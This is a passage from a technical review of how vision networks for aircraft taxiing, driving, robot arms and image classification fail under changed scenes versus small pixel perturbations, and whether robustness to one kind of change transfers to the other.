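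The "learned distribution" came from a search that repeatedly shifts its sampling towards scenes that caused failures. After about 1,200 runs, 79% of its samples fell between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, so it had found the intersection without a map. However, adding pictures from this distribution helped less than adding ordinary ones, so the scenes where a network fails are not necessarily the best ones for improving it.

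Retraining also helps classify the causes of failure. The failures on dim mornings seem to come from missing training data. A network trained on the same number of pictures taken throughout the day performed consistently at all hours, so the dim pictures must have contained enough information.

The shadow is harder to classify. It was simply unfamiliar if few of the original training pictures contained one. But a shadow's direction in the picture depends on the aircraft's heading relative to the sun. If the training pictures with shadows all came from one time of day, the network could have learned to use the shadow as a spurious feature for estimating heading, which would cause errors at other hours. Switching shadows off proves that they caused errors, but both explanations are consistent with that result and with the success of retraining at all hours. A better test would keep the aircraft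 still, turn only its shadow, and check whether the estimated heading turns with it.

Part of the problem at the intersection is missing information, because a single picture with no visible markings gives little basis for an estimate accurate to 1.5 metres. Even with extra training pictures from that area, the aircraft typically strayed by several metres, though it rarely left the runway. The system as a whole could do better by using earlier pictures or a compass to hold its course until the markings reappear.

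Cones in front of an orange vehicle also provide less information because they don't stand out by colour, but their shape remains visible. A network that relied less on colour might still detect them.

The TaxiNet results therefore support distribution shift more than spurious features as a cause of scene failures. Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues considered clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system. The simulated runs also can't show whether the same shadows would cause failures on a real aircraft.

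### Rules that describe a detector's failures

Plotting one scene parameter at a time works poorly for a street with four cars, each with its own position, heading, model and colour. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, used rule-learning algorithms instead. They tested SqueezeDet, a car detector trained on 10,000 pictures from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. For each of four Scenic programs, they rendered 950 scenes, marked the detector's output on each as correct or incorrect, and extracted rules describing the scene parameters associated with failure. They then added each rule to its program and rendered 500 new scenes to see whether the detector failed more often.

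| Scene | Best rule for failure | Failures before | Failures under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts across a traffic island | Car within 8.84 m and of one particular model | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hides another at a junction | Nearer car within 11.3 m, after 7:30 am, any weather but "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merge, with the rising sun ahead | Before 8 am, "neutral" weather, limits on one car's heading and another's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
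| Car abruptly changes lanes | Three particular car models, limits on three colour values | 10.4% | 57.3% |

In the traffic-island scene, the detector did worse when the car was close. When the car was more than about 11 metres away, the share of correct results rose from 65.3% to 89.4%. A crash is most likely at close range, where a missed car leaves the least time to brake. The test had no moving vehicle, so it doesn't show how many of these errors would cause a crash.

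The narrower rules are less useful. If the program picks car models and colours with equal probability, only about one scene in 180,000 would satisfy the lane-change rule by chance. Kim and colleagues report that their rules cover most of the original range of scenes, so they must measure coverage differently. The method that learned the lane-change rule starts from individual failures and searches for conditions that hold near them, so it can produce an accurate rule that explains hardly any of the detector's errors.

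The rules also describe correlations, and Kim and colleagues did not follow them up with a test like switching off the shadow. A car eight metres away is large and clear, so missing information is an unlikely cause. Close cars may have been rare in the training pictures, but confirming this would require counting them. In the sunrise scene, glare may have hidden part of the picture, though the rule's conditions on heading and colour have no obvious link to glare.

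The simulator, Grand Theft Auto V, sometimes placed unwanted pedestrians near the camera, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues suspected that this was why they found no strong rule for the junction scene. They also kept the camera in one place for each program, so the rules may not apply on other streets.

### Small pixel changes in a closed loop

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) changed pixels instead of scenes in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, the best counterpart to the TaxiNet study. They too used X-Plane to simulate a taxiing aircraft with a camera on its right wing. The aircraft moved at 5 metres per second, and the camera took one picture per second. Their network was much smaller than usual and received only an 8-by-16 grid of grey values. In 400 ordinary runs between 9 am and 3 pm, under four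 cloud conditions, it brought the aircraft to within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds.

For each image, a verification program computed the perturbation within an ℓ∞ bound that pushed the rudder command furthest to one side. A tree search chose whether to push left or right each second, with the aim of moving the aircraft more than ten metres from the centreline.

The search found a failure with a bound of 0.028, slightly below the common bound of 8/255, and needed 26 seconds. It found none at 0.027, although a better search might have. Random perturbations were far less harmful. Even with a bound of 0.035 and the most harmful of 5,000 chosen each second, the aircraft stayed within five metres of the centreline.

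With a bound of 0.040, errors that pushed constantly to one side were enough to cause a failure, but with 0.035 they had to turn the aircraft one way and then swing it sharply the other way. Compositional falsification could miss this kind of case in a system that steers, because errors that changed direction did more harm than a constant one.

The attack also suggested that the network relied on the taxiway's edge lines and centreline dashes. It darkened the edge lines until they were hard to see, and it steered the aircraft across the centreline in a gap between two dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the attack from starting points that made the aircraft cross at a dash instead, the aircraft stayed on the taxiway.

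This result weakens the claim that scene search finds different failures from pixel-level search. TaxiNet failed worst where an intersection hid the markings, and Julian and colleagues' network was easiest to fool where a gap left fewer markings in view. The networks were different, but both searches suggested a dependence on painted lines. The overlap is limited, because a perturbation bounded at 0.028 can't produce a hard shadow. Shadows also occur naturally on a clear afternoon, whereas the pixel-level failure requires someone to alter the camera feed for nearly half a minute.

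Evidence from driving is weaker. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) perturbed the camera images, but not the laser scans, of two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. One attack changed each pixel value by at most 4 or 8 brightness steps (an ℓ∞ bound) to make detectors register objects that were not there. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

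Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100. When the attack altered every frame, its score fell to 23.4 with the smaller bound and 5.4 with the larger one. With the larger bound, it collided with vehicles five times and ran one red light. Transfuser stayed about as close to the centre of its lane as it did without the attack, so the perturbations mostly caused collisions and other offences rather than bad steering. Interfuser, which has a separate safety controller, scored 74.2 without the attack and between 35 and 70 under it.

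These numbers come from a single route of 1,130 metres, where one extra collision lowers a score from 100 to 60. Some results are hard to explain as effects of an attack. Transfuser did worse when the smaller perturbation altered every fourth frame than when it altered every frame, and Interfuser scored a perfect 100 under one form of electromagnetic interference. The experiment shows that small perturbations can lead to simulated crashes, but it can't be used to rank the perturbations by severity.

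A fair comparison would test one system under both pixel noise and scene changes, and judge it by the same requirement both times. Hamdi and colleagues had already described a framework that allows this. The same search can vary either pixel noise or scene parameters, and the framework scores the driving system over a whole run.

### Driving with familiar cues removed

Recent scene tests in CARLA come closer to identifying spurious features. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one includes a change absent from the standard CARLA scenarios, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven driving systems, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data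 succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were solvable.

Some changes removed a cue but left the obstacle in place. One system, TransFuser++, got past some construction sites, with a combined score of 33 out of 100, but scored zero without the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero without the traffic cones, although the large warning sign remained. PlanT also swerved for a construction site in the next lane and for a mailbox on the centreline, though neither blocked its path.

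Removing the cue stopped PlanT from avoiding a real obstacle, while adding a similar cue made it avoid a harmless one. Unfamiliarity alone is a weaker explanation for errors in both directions. PlanT probably learned the cones as a spurious feature from CARLA's construction sites, where they always stand beside a blocked lane.

However, PlanT receives the true positions of objects from the simulator instead of camera images, so its failures come from what it learned to do with correct information. Replacing TaxiNet's estimates with true values, by contrast, removed every failure. A closed-loop scene failure is therefore not necessarily a perception failure, and testers need to substitute true values before blaming the perception model.

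The type of change also mattered. Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed the four strongest systems with a score that combines success rate and driving quality. The score fell by 53.6% when the situation required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping at a fully blocked road, by 33.6% when the car had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and by 7.2% when it only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual. Most systems handled stop signs with altered surfaces. All four scored zero when a wall blocked the road, and in four of the five cases the wall had a full-size picture of a road on it. TransFuser++ failed there too, although its laser scanner measures distance, which a picture should not affect.

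### Robots with a moved camera

Robot arms offer a larger set of controlled tests. *LIBERO-Plus* modifies LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. *DIVA* (2026) reports that LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, including 1,599 with a changed camera, 1,142 with changed lighting and 1,525 with a changed object layout. It also reports that, under the official rules, a policy (the network that controls the robot) trains only on the unchanged tasks.

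The table gives success rates in per cent. "Noise" covers blur and random distortions, which are pixel changes that no attacker has optimised.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Light | Layout | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 49.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| MCF-Proto (May 2026) | – | 69.7 | 98.3 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
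| w²VLA (June 2026) | 88.6 | 9.8 | 87.0 | 67.3 | 88.1 |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 98.2 | 60.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 | – |

In every row, changed light causes far fewer failures than a moved camera. Part of the reason is that the camera moves are large, since the benchmark can double the camera's distance or swing it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. Another reason is that many of these robots have a second camera on the wrist, which moves with the arm and gives a steady close-up view. When *LIBERO-Plus* replaced the main camera's images with black frames, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks. When both cameras' images were black, success fell almost to zero. Resistance to changed light can therefore come from where a camera is placed as well as from what the network has learned.

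*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which presents MCF-Proto, offers a geometric explanation for the camera failures. Many policies express movements in coordinates fixed to the room. If the camera never moves during training, an object's position in the picture reliably indicates where the hand should go. Once the camera moves, the same position corresponds to a different point in the room, which makes it a spurious feature. MCF-Proto instead expresses movements relative to a frame it derives from the current observation.

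The layout results in *LIBERO-Plus* fit a similar account. Several policies did almost as well with distracting objects added but much worse with the target moved, which suggests that the policies had partly memorised where to reach.

After further training on more than 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions, one version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% with a changed layout. Training with varied cameras both supplies missing data and breaks the link between picture position and movement, so either or both could explain the gain. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) describes a similar pattern for cars in CARLA, where driving gets worse when the sensor arrangement differs between training and testing, and training with several arrangements reduces the harm.

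Newer policies have not reliably solved the problem. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on unchanged tasks but 60.9% with a changed camera, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows the clearest contrast between pixel and scene changes. Image noise lowered the success rate of its policy, w²VLA, by half a percentage point, while a changed camera lowered it by 78.8 points. Tolerance of random pixel changes evidently does not ensure tolerance of a new viewpoint, though a policy trained against optimised perturbations might behave differently.

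## Comparisons across many models

Tests of a single driving system or robot policy can't show whether models that resist pixel-level attacks generally perform better in changed scenes. Researchers can test this more directly with image classifiers, because hundreds are publicly available, including many trained to resist attacks, and all of them can be run on the same unedited photographs.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The models are now old, but researchers making later comparisons still use the study's methods and dispute its results.

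### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to explain the main difficulty in comparing models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, a loss of 5 points. Model B scores 90% and 76%, a loss of 14 points. B is slightly better on the shifted photographs only because it is a better classifier in general, while A keeps much more of its accuracy. Ranking models by the size of the loss would not be fair either, since a model that guesses at random would lose no accuracy.

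Their solution is to compare each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted set, and let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted set, and those with 90% typically reach 79%. Then model A has an effective robustness of +7 points, and model B has an effective robustness of −3 points.

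Taori and colleagues found β by plotting the two accuracies of 78 ordinary models against each other and fitting a straight line. They first converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 100%. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of errors, counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%.

A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers both accuracies. The second measure, relative robustness, therefore compares a treated model f′ with the untreated model f from which it was derived:

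τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If model A's untreated version scored 77% on the shifted set, A has a relative robustness of −2 points despite its effective robustness of +7 points. A method is worth using only if both numbers are positive. Some later work defines effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy.

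### Attack resistance and unedited photographs

Besides the 78 ordinary models, the collection had 86 with some treatment meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data. (These published counts add up to 194, not 204.) The natural test sets contain only unedited images:

- **ImageNetV2** repeats the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set, with new photographs.
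- **ObjectNet** shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-A** contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- **ImageNet-Vid-Robust** and **YTBB-Robust** contain frames from videos.
- **ImageNet-R**, which Taori and colleagues analysed separately, contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

ObjectNet comes closest to the changed scenes of the rendering experiments.

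For comparison, Taori and colleagues tested the same models on ImageNet pictures altered by 38 corruptions and by projected gradient descent attacks. The corruptions are filters that add noise, blur or simulated weather to a finished picture. The attacks used four small bounds, the largest being 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

They then asked whether models that did well on altered pictures also had effective robustness on ImageNetV2, leaving out the ordinary models. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relation. A fuller set of correlations in the appendix gives slightly different values and covers the other test sets:

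| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |

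The ObjectNet figure is better evidence than the best-known figures, those for ImageNetV2, because ObjectNet's scenes really differ. On ObjectNet, the attack-resistant models did about as well as other models of the same accuracy, or slightly worse. On ImageNetV2, the line for ordinary models fits almost perfectly, and even the largest outlier among the accurate models was only 2.1 points above it. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, according to *Prompting without Panic* (2025), so chance alone can move a score by about half a point. With so little variation to explain, any correlation would probably be low.

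An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of the standard photographs correctly and 21% of the attacked ones. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 raised accuracy on the attacked photographs to 60% but lowered accuracy on the standard ones to 62.4%, a loss of almost 14 points. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by only 1.3 points, from −0.8 to +0.5.

Standard accuracy fell to 47.9% for the network trained with a bound of 8/255, below the 56.5% of AlexNet, the weakest ordinary model in the collection. The line used to calculate β therefore has no data at that accuracy, and the network's effective robustness of +1.4 points depends on extending the line below the data.

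### Neighbouring video frames

The last two rows of the table look very different. In these tests, a model classifies one frame of a video and then up to 20 nearby frames that look much the same to a person. An error on any nearby frame counts as a failure.

Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, so they were steadier from frame to frame than ordinary models of the same accuracy. But they were also less accurate to begin with. Taori and colleagues could compare each adversarially trained ResNet-50 with its ordinary counterpart, and for these models relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

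The 6.7 and the −8.5 describe different groups of models. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. If the ResNet-50 without adversarial training lies close to the line, the adversarially trained networks lost about 13 points because they were less accurate on the starting frames, and regained 4.3 because they were steadier. The network without adversarial training is still the better choice.

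One possible reason adversarial training helps with neighbouring frames but not with ObjectNet is that the differences between two frames, though often larger than the usual attack bounds, are small, local and spread over the picture, like those an attack makes. Besides resistance to attacks, the best predictors of steadiness between frames included resistance to JPEG compression (a correlation of 0.80), elastic distortion (0.75 or less) and random noise (about 0.7). A network whose output changes only gradually as an image is altered should resist all of these.

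The two kinds of test also measure different things. The frame test starts with a picture already in the new setting and measures only whether the network's answer holds in nearby frames. A network that recognises fish by blue water can pass because the water is still blue in the next frame. When the setting changes, the water may be gone, and the network's steady response to blue no longer helps. Taori and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the theory that adversarial training favours features that are hard to alter, whether or not they are the right ones.

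Models that coped well with simulated fog and lower contrast, however, tended to do worse on neighbouring frames, with correlations between about −0.5 and −0.64. Taori and colleagues also observed that networks trained against projected gradient descent became less robust to changes in contrast. Fog changes the whole picture smoothly, while an attack mostly adds fine patterns, so making a model more resistant to one may make it less resistant to the other.

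### Paintings and sculptures

ImageNet-R provides the strongest evidence for transfer. One adversarially trained model, which also had layers for removing noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. It therefore recognised more renditions than a counterpart without these changes, though it was worse on ordinary photographs. Another model, trained with AdvProp, which mixes attacked and clean pictures, reached 57.8% accuracy, the highest of any model without extra training data.

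The result is real, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to adversarial training, because the first model also had unusual layers. Across all the treated models, attack resistance and effective robustness on ImageNet-R correlated at only 0.30.

A painting of a dog keeps the dog's outline but not the fine texture of its fur, so a network that relies on shape should have an advantage. Adversarial training does seem to make networks rely more on shape. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary versions, using pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. When the models chose one of the two classes, the ordinary versions chose the shape 29% of the time and the adversarially trained ones 72%. Relying on shape probably helps with paintings, but it may not help with a rotated chair in a strange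 room, because the chair's outline changes while its texture stays the same.

### Larger and more varied training sets

Only one treatment in Taori and colleagues' collection improved effective robustness on several natural test sets, and that was training on more varied data. The gains on ImageNetV2 were modest:

| Model and extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
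| ResNeXt, 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student), 300 million pictures | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101, the same 300 million pictures | −0.2 |

On ImageNet-R, the best model with extra data gained 29.1 points. But collections from social media may contain many paintings and cartoons, which would make the test a smaller shift for models trained on them than for the others.

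The last two rows of the table show that the size of the collection isn't decisive. Taori and colleagues shrank the ImageNet training set, either keeping as little as one picture in 32 or removing up to seven eighths of the classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. Adding more pictures of the same kind apparently moves a model along the trend line but not above it. The experiment included no training set larger than ImageNet, so they could not rule out that extra data starts to help only beyond that size.

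In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The "attacks" were colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, corruptions and the renditions of ImageNet-R. They used no gradients and had no limit on pixel changes. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the share of attacks that succeeded, and a tenfold increase in the number of parameters with a drop of 13.4 points.

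However, larger models usually get more data, and the correlation between model size and amount of data was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of a tenfold increase in data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of model size stayed at 12.5. Going from the smallest training set to the largest, the estimate that ignores model size implies an improvement of about 13 points, and the joint estimate implies only about 2. The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many came close but did not match it.

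Hesse and colleagues found that more data can raise one kind of robustness while lowering the other. They measured each kind as a share of ordinary accuracy, so a score of 0.60 means that a model keeps 60% of its ordinary accuracy. Their shifted pictures were renditions, sketches, stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes.

| Comparison | Kept under attack | Kept on shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
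| Transformers, ImageNet with 1,000 classes | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Transformers, ImageNet with about 21,000 classes | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary image models | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Vision-language models with the same type of image network | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The vision-language models, which learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, were on average as accurate on drawings and renditions as on photographs, but they were easier to attack than their counterparts. Their training data surely contained drawings, but Hesse and colleagues point out that this can't fully explain that accuracy, because the vision-language models also outperformed image-only models trained on similarly large collections.

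Large models are also sensitive to simple edits. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta and found that compression, blur and changes in brightness considerably altered the models' internal representations of images.

### Later evidence on attack resistance

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse and colleagues studied 326 models, more than Taori and colleagues did, and reached a similar conclusion about attacks. Across all the models, they found no statistically significant correlation between resistance to attacks and robustness on shifted images. An earlier study had reported a positive correlation, and they also found one, of 0.69, when they included only models like those in that study. The correlation therefore depends heavily on which models a researcher includes.

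The correlation also depends on architecture. It was positive for transformers and negative for convolutional networks, but the negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

Part of the negative correlation may be explained by 57 models trained with three modern recipes, which use longer training and more varied alterations of the training pictures but no adversarial training. With the longest recipe, the share of accuracy kept under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.47, while the share kept on shifted pictures fell from 0.52 to 0.31. But the resistance may be limited to weaker attacks, since nearly all models without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. With the same recipe, the share kept on corrupted pictures fell from 0.50 to 0.06, a drop so large that there may have been a problem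 with the evaluation.

The 11 matched pairs are easier to interpret. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy on ordinary pictures from 82% to 74%. It raised the average share of that accuracy kept on shifted pictures from 0.60 to 0.63, but this difference was not statistically significant. Multiplying the averages gives an accuracy on shifted pictures of roughly 49% without adversarial training and 47% with it. On the video frames, too, adversarially trained models kept a slightly larger share of a lower ordinary accuracy.

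*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) extended the comparison to newer models, auditing 22 vision-language models in April 2026. Six were versions of CLIP that other researchers had hardened by further training on adversarially perturbed images. The hardened versions scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, lower than ordinary CLIP on both. SigLIP2, a newer family without such hardening, did best overall.

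RTA-100 is the more interesting of the two because it isolates a change to the scene. It contains 1,000 photographs of objects with a printed or handwritten label attached that names something else. CLIP learned from web pictures whose captions often repeat the words in the image, so text is a plausible spurious feature for it. Maps of the image regions that influenced the answer showed that this influence was concentrated on the words in ordinary CLIP and more spread out in the hardened versions. The words still misled the hardened versions, so a network can learn to resist attacks without learning to ignore the label. The theory would predict this result for a feature too large for a small perturbation to erase.

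The ImageNet-A result needs more caution. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 therefore scored close to chance, while above that level each extra percentage point of standard accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. If CLIP models behave at all similarly, a small loss of general accuracy during hardening could explain a large drop on ImageNet-A. Jia and colleagues describe the standard accuracies as comparable but did not adjust for the differences. The audit also compares the average of three ordinary OpenAI versions of CLIP with the average of six hardened ones, rather than comparing matched pairs.

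Attack resistance is also a poor indicator of whether a model sees as people do. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports only a weak average correlation between attack resistance and similarity to human vision across 118 models, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports no significant correlation among 17 attack-resistant models.

Digitally corrupted images can still help predict which images classifiers will get wrong. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used photographs that had been rephotographed from a screen or a print under many conditions. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the images by how well the classifier's confidence in the right answer held up under digital corruptions. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images on which confidence held up worst accounted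 for 67% of the failures on screen recaptures and 45% of those on prints. Ranking by confidence on the original image instead identified 58% and 36% of the failures.

This is consistent with the low correlations in Taori and colleagues' table because Wei and colleagues predicted which images a given model would get wrong, whereas Taori and colleagues asked which models would do better than expected. A model may misclassify an image near its decision boundary under many kinds of change, even if training the model to resist one kind doesn't help it resist the others. Also, recapturing a picture changes the light and camera settings but not the objects or their background.

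### What correlation across models cannot show

Published models differ in architecture, training data, size and accuracy all at once, so a correlation between two of their properties may come from a third. For example, across the 326 models in Hesse and colleagues' study, those that resisted attacks better lost less accuracy when a background from another class replaced one from the same class. This suggests that adversarial training might reduce reliance on spurious features, but it did not in the matched pairs, where the score for attention to the object was 0.94 for ordinary models and 0.93 for adversarially trained ones.

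Taori and colleagues found the same problem with colour. Earlier work had reported that robustness to changes in brightness, hue and saturation correlated with stability on video at about 0.95. When they controlled for ordinary accuracy, which improves both, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.5. They also tested a network trained on pictures with altered saturation. It lost only 1% of its accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary network, but it lost almost as much as the ordinary network on neighbouring video frames (18% compared with 19%).

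Photographs rarely isolate one scene factor. If a model fails on an ObjectNet picture of a chair lying on a bed, the cause could be the rotation, the bed, the light or the camera angle, and there is no matching picture in which only one of these differs. *CNS-Bench* (2025) deals with part of this problem by applying one shift at a time, such as a cartoon style, in gradual steps. The ranking of models changed with the type of shift, which an average over many photographs would hide. Larger models did better, partly because they were more accurate on standard pictures. However, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was more accurate than the transformer DeiT3 on standard pictures but less robust to the shifts.

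A correlation near zero could also result from strong effects that cancel out. Adversarial training could make a network more robust to small changes but more dependent on large spurious features, and a single score on mixed photographs would show neither effect. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare networks that differ only in the changes they were trained on, using tests that alter one thing at a time.

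## Training against one kind of change and testing on the other

The third claim is that pixel-level robustness does not remove scene failures. The most direct way to test it is to train several copies of one network. The copies share an architecture, a set of pictures and a training schedule, and differ only in how the experimenter changes the pictures during training. With adversarial training, each copy learns the weights that minimise

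average over pictures of [ max over allowed changes of loss(F(changed picture), correct answer) ]

The changed picture is x + δ in pixel-level training and R(θ + π) in scene-level training. The experimenter then tests every copy on both kinds of change.

A network trained on pixel perturbations may fail on changed scenes because those scenes are too hard for any network of its size. A copy trained on changed scenes rules out this explanation if it handles them, and a copy trained without either kind of change gives the baseline failure rate. Few experiments include all three copies, and most of those that do rotate and shift finished images instead of rendering new scenes.

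### Pixel attacks, rotations and shifts

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, come closest to the full design. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss based on how far the worst allowed change moves the network's output. They attacked each network with projected gradient descent under an ℓ∞ bound, with the worst of 300 combinations of rotation and shift, and with both at once.

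| Training | Unaltered pictures | Pixel attack | Rotation and shift | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks | 86.4% | 54.1% | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| Rotations and shifts | 95.5% | 0.0% | 82.3% | 0.0% |
| Random mix of all three attacks | 85.5% | 52.7% | 77.9% | 37.6% |

Pixel-level training raised accuracy under the pixel attack by 54 percentage points but lowered accuracy on rotated and shifted pictures by 10. Under rotation and shift, the pixel-trained network kept only 18% of its accuracy on unaltered pictures, while the ordinary network kept 28%, so the pixel-trained network's lower accuracy on unaltered pictures doesn't explain the loss. Training on rotations and shifts gave no protection against the pixel attack.

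Other studies also found that little robustness transfers, but in them pixel-level training helped slightly instead of making matters worse. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, it raised worst-case accuracy on rotated and shifted pictures from 2.8% to 6.0%. Tramèr and Boneh found a rise from 5.9% to about 9%. Networks trained on rotations and shifts reach about 80%.

On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy, from 26.0% to 1.2%. Almost all of it came from shifts. Accuracy on shifts alone fell from 89.8% to 34.1%, while accuracy on rotations alone rose by one percentage point. This fits Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, in which a shift hides the one feature that resists pixel noise. The later MNIST experiments can't confirm the drop, because their ordinary networks already scored close to zero.

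Worst-case scores this low can also hide a modest benefit. With a single random rotation and shift per CIFAR-10 picture, Engstrom and colleagues' pixel-trained network scored 58.3% and the ordinary one 60.9%. But the pixel-trained network was 12 points worse on unaltered pictures, so it kept 73% of its accuracy, compared with 66% for the ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern on neighbouring video frames, where they were steadier but no more accurate.

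The two kinds of training also affect ordinary accuracy differently. In Rowe and colleagues' experiment, pixel-level training lowered it by seven points, and training on rotations and shifts raised it by two. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) gives a theoretical reason: under certain assumptions about the data, resistance to transformations that leave the label unchanged does not conflict with ordinary accuracy.

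A network can learn robustness to both kinds of change if it trains on both. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this is nearly impossible in their simple model, but on CIFAR-10 their best network scored 65.7% against an attacker who could choose either pixel noise or a rotation and shift for each picture. An attacker who combined weaker versions of both lowered the score to 56.0%.

### Warped and compressed pictures

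Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) covered a wider range of changes in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack at several strengths, and tested them against 32 attacks. Three of the five kinds limit the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 size of the pixel change. A fourth alters the numbers that JPEG compression computes from a picture. The fifth, an elastic attack, moves pixels along a smooth field, so the object looks stretched. It is the nearest of the five to a change of shape or viewpoint.

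Training against strong elastic attacks improved accuracy against them but lowered it against all four other kinds. Part of that drop may be a general loss of accuracy, since Kang and colleagues chose the strongest attacks to be severe enough to hurt accuracy in training or confuse people.

Training with the ℓ2 norm transferred better than training with ℓ∞. It gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against every other kind, including elastic attacks.

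Kang and colleagues also warn against testing transfer at a single attack strength. Robustness to pixel noise appears to transfer to an elastic attack that is so weak it fools hardly any network, and appears not to transfer to one so strong that it fools them all. Kang and colleagues therefore relied only on patterns that held over a range of strengths.

### Reliance on backgrounds

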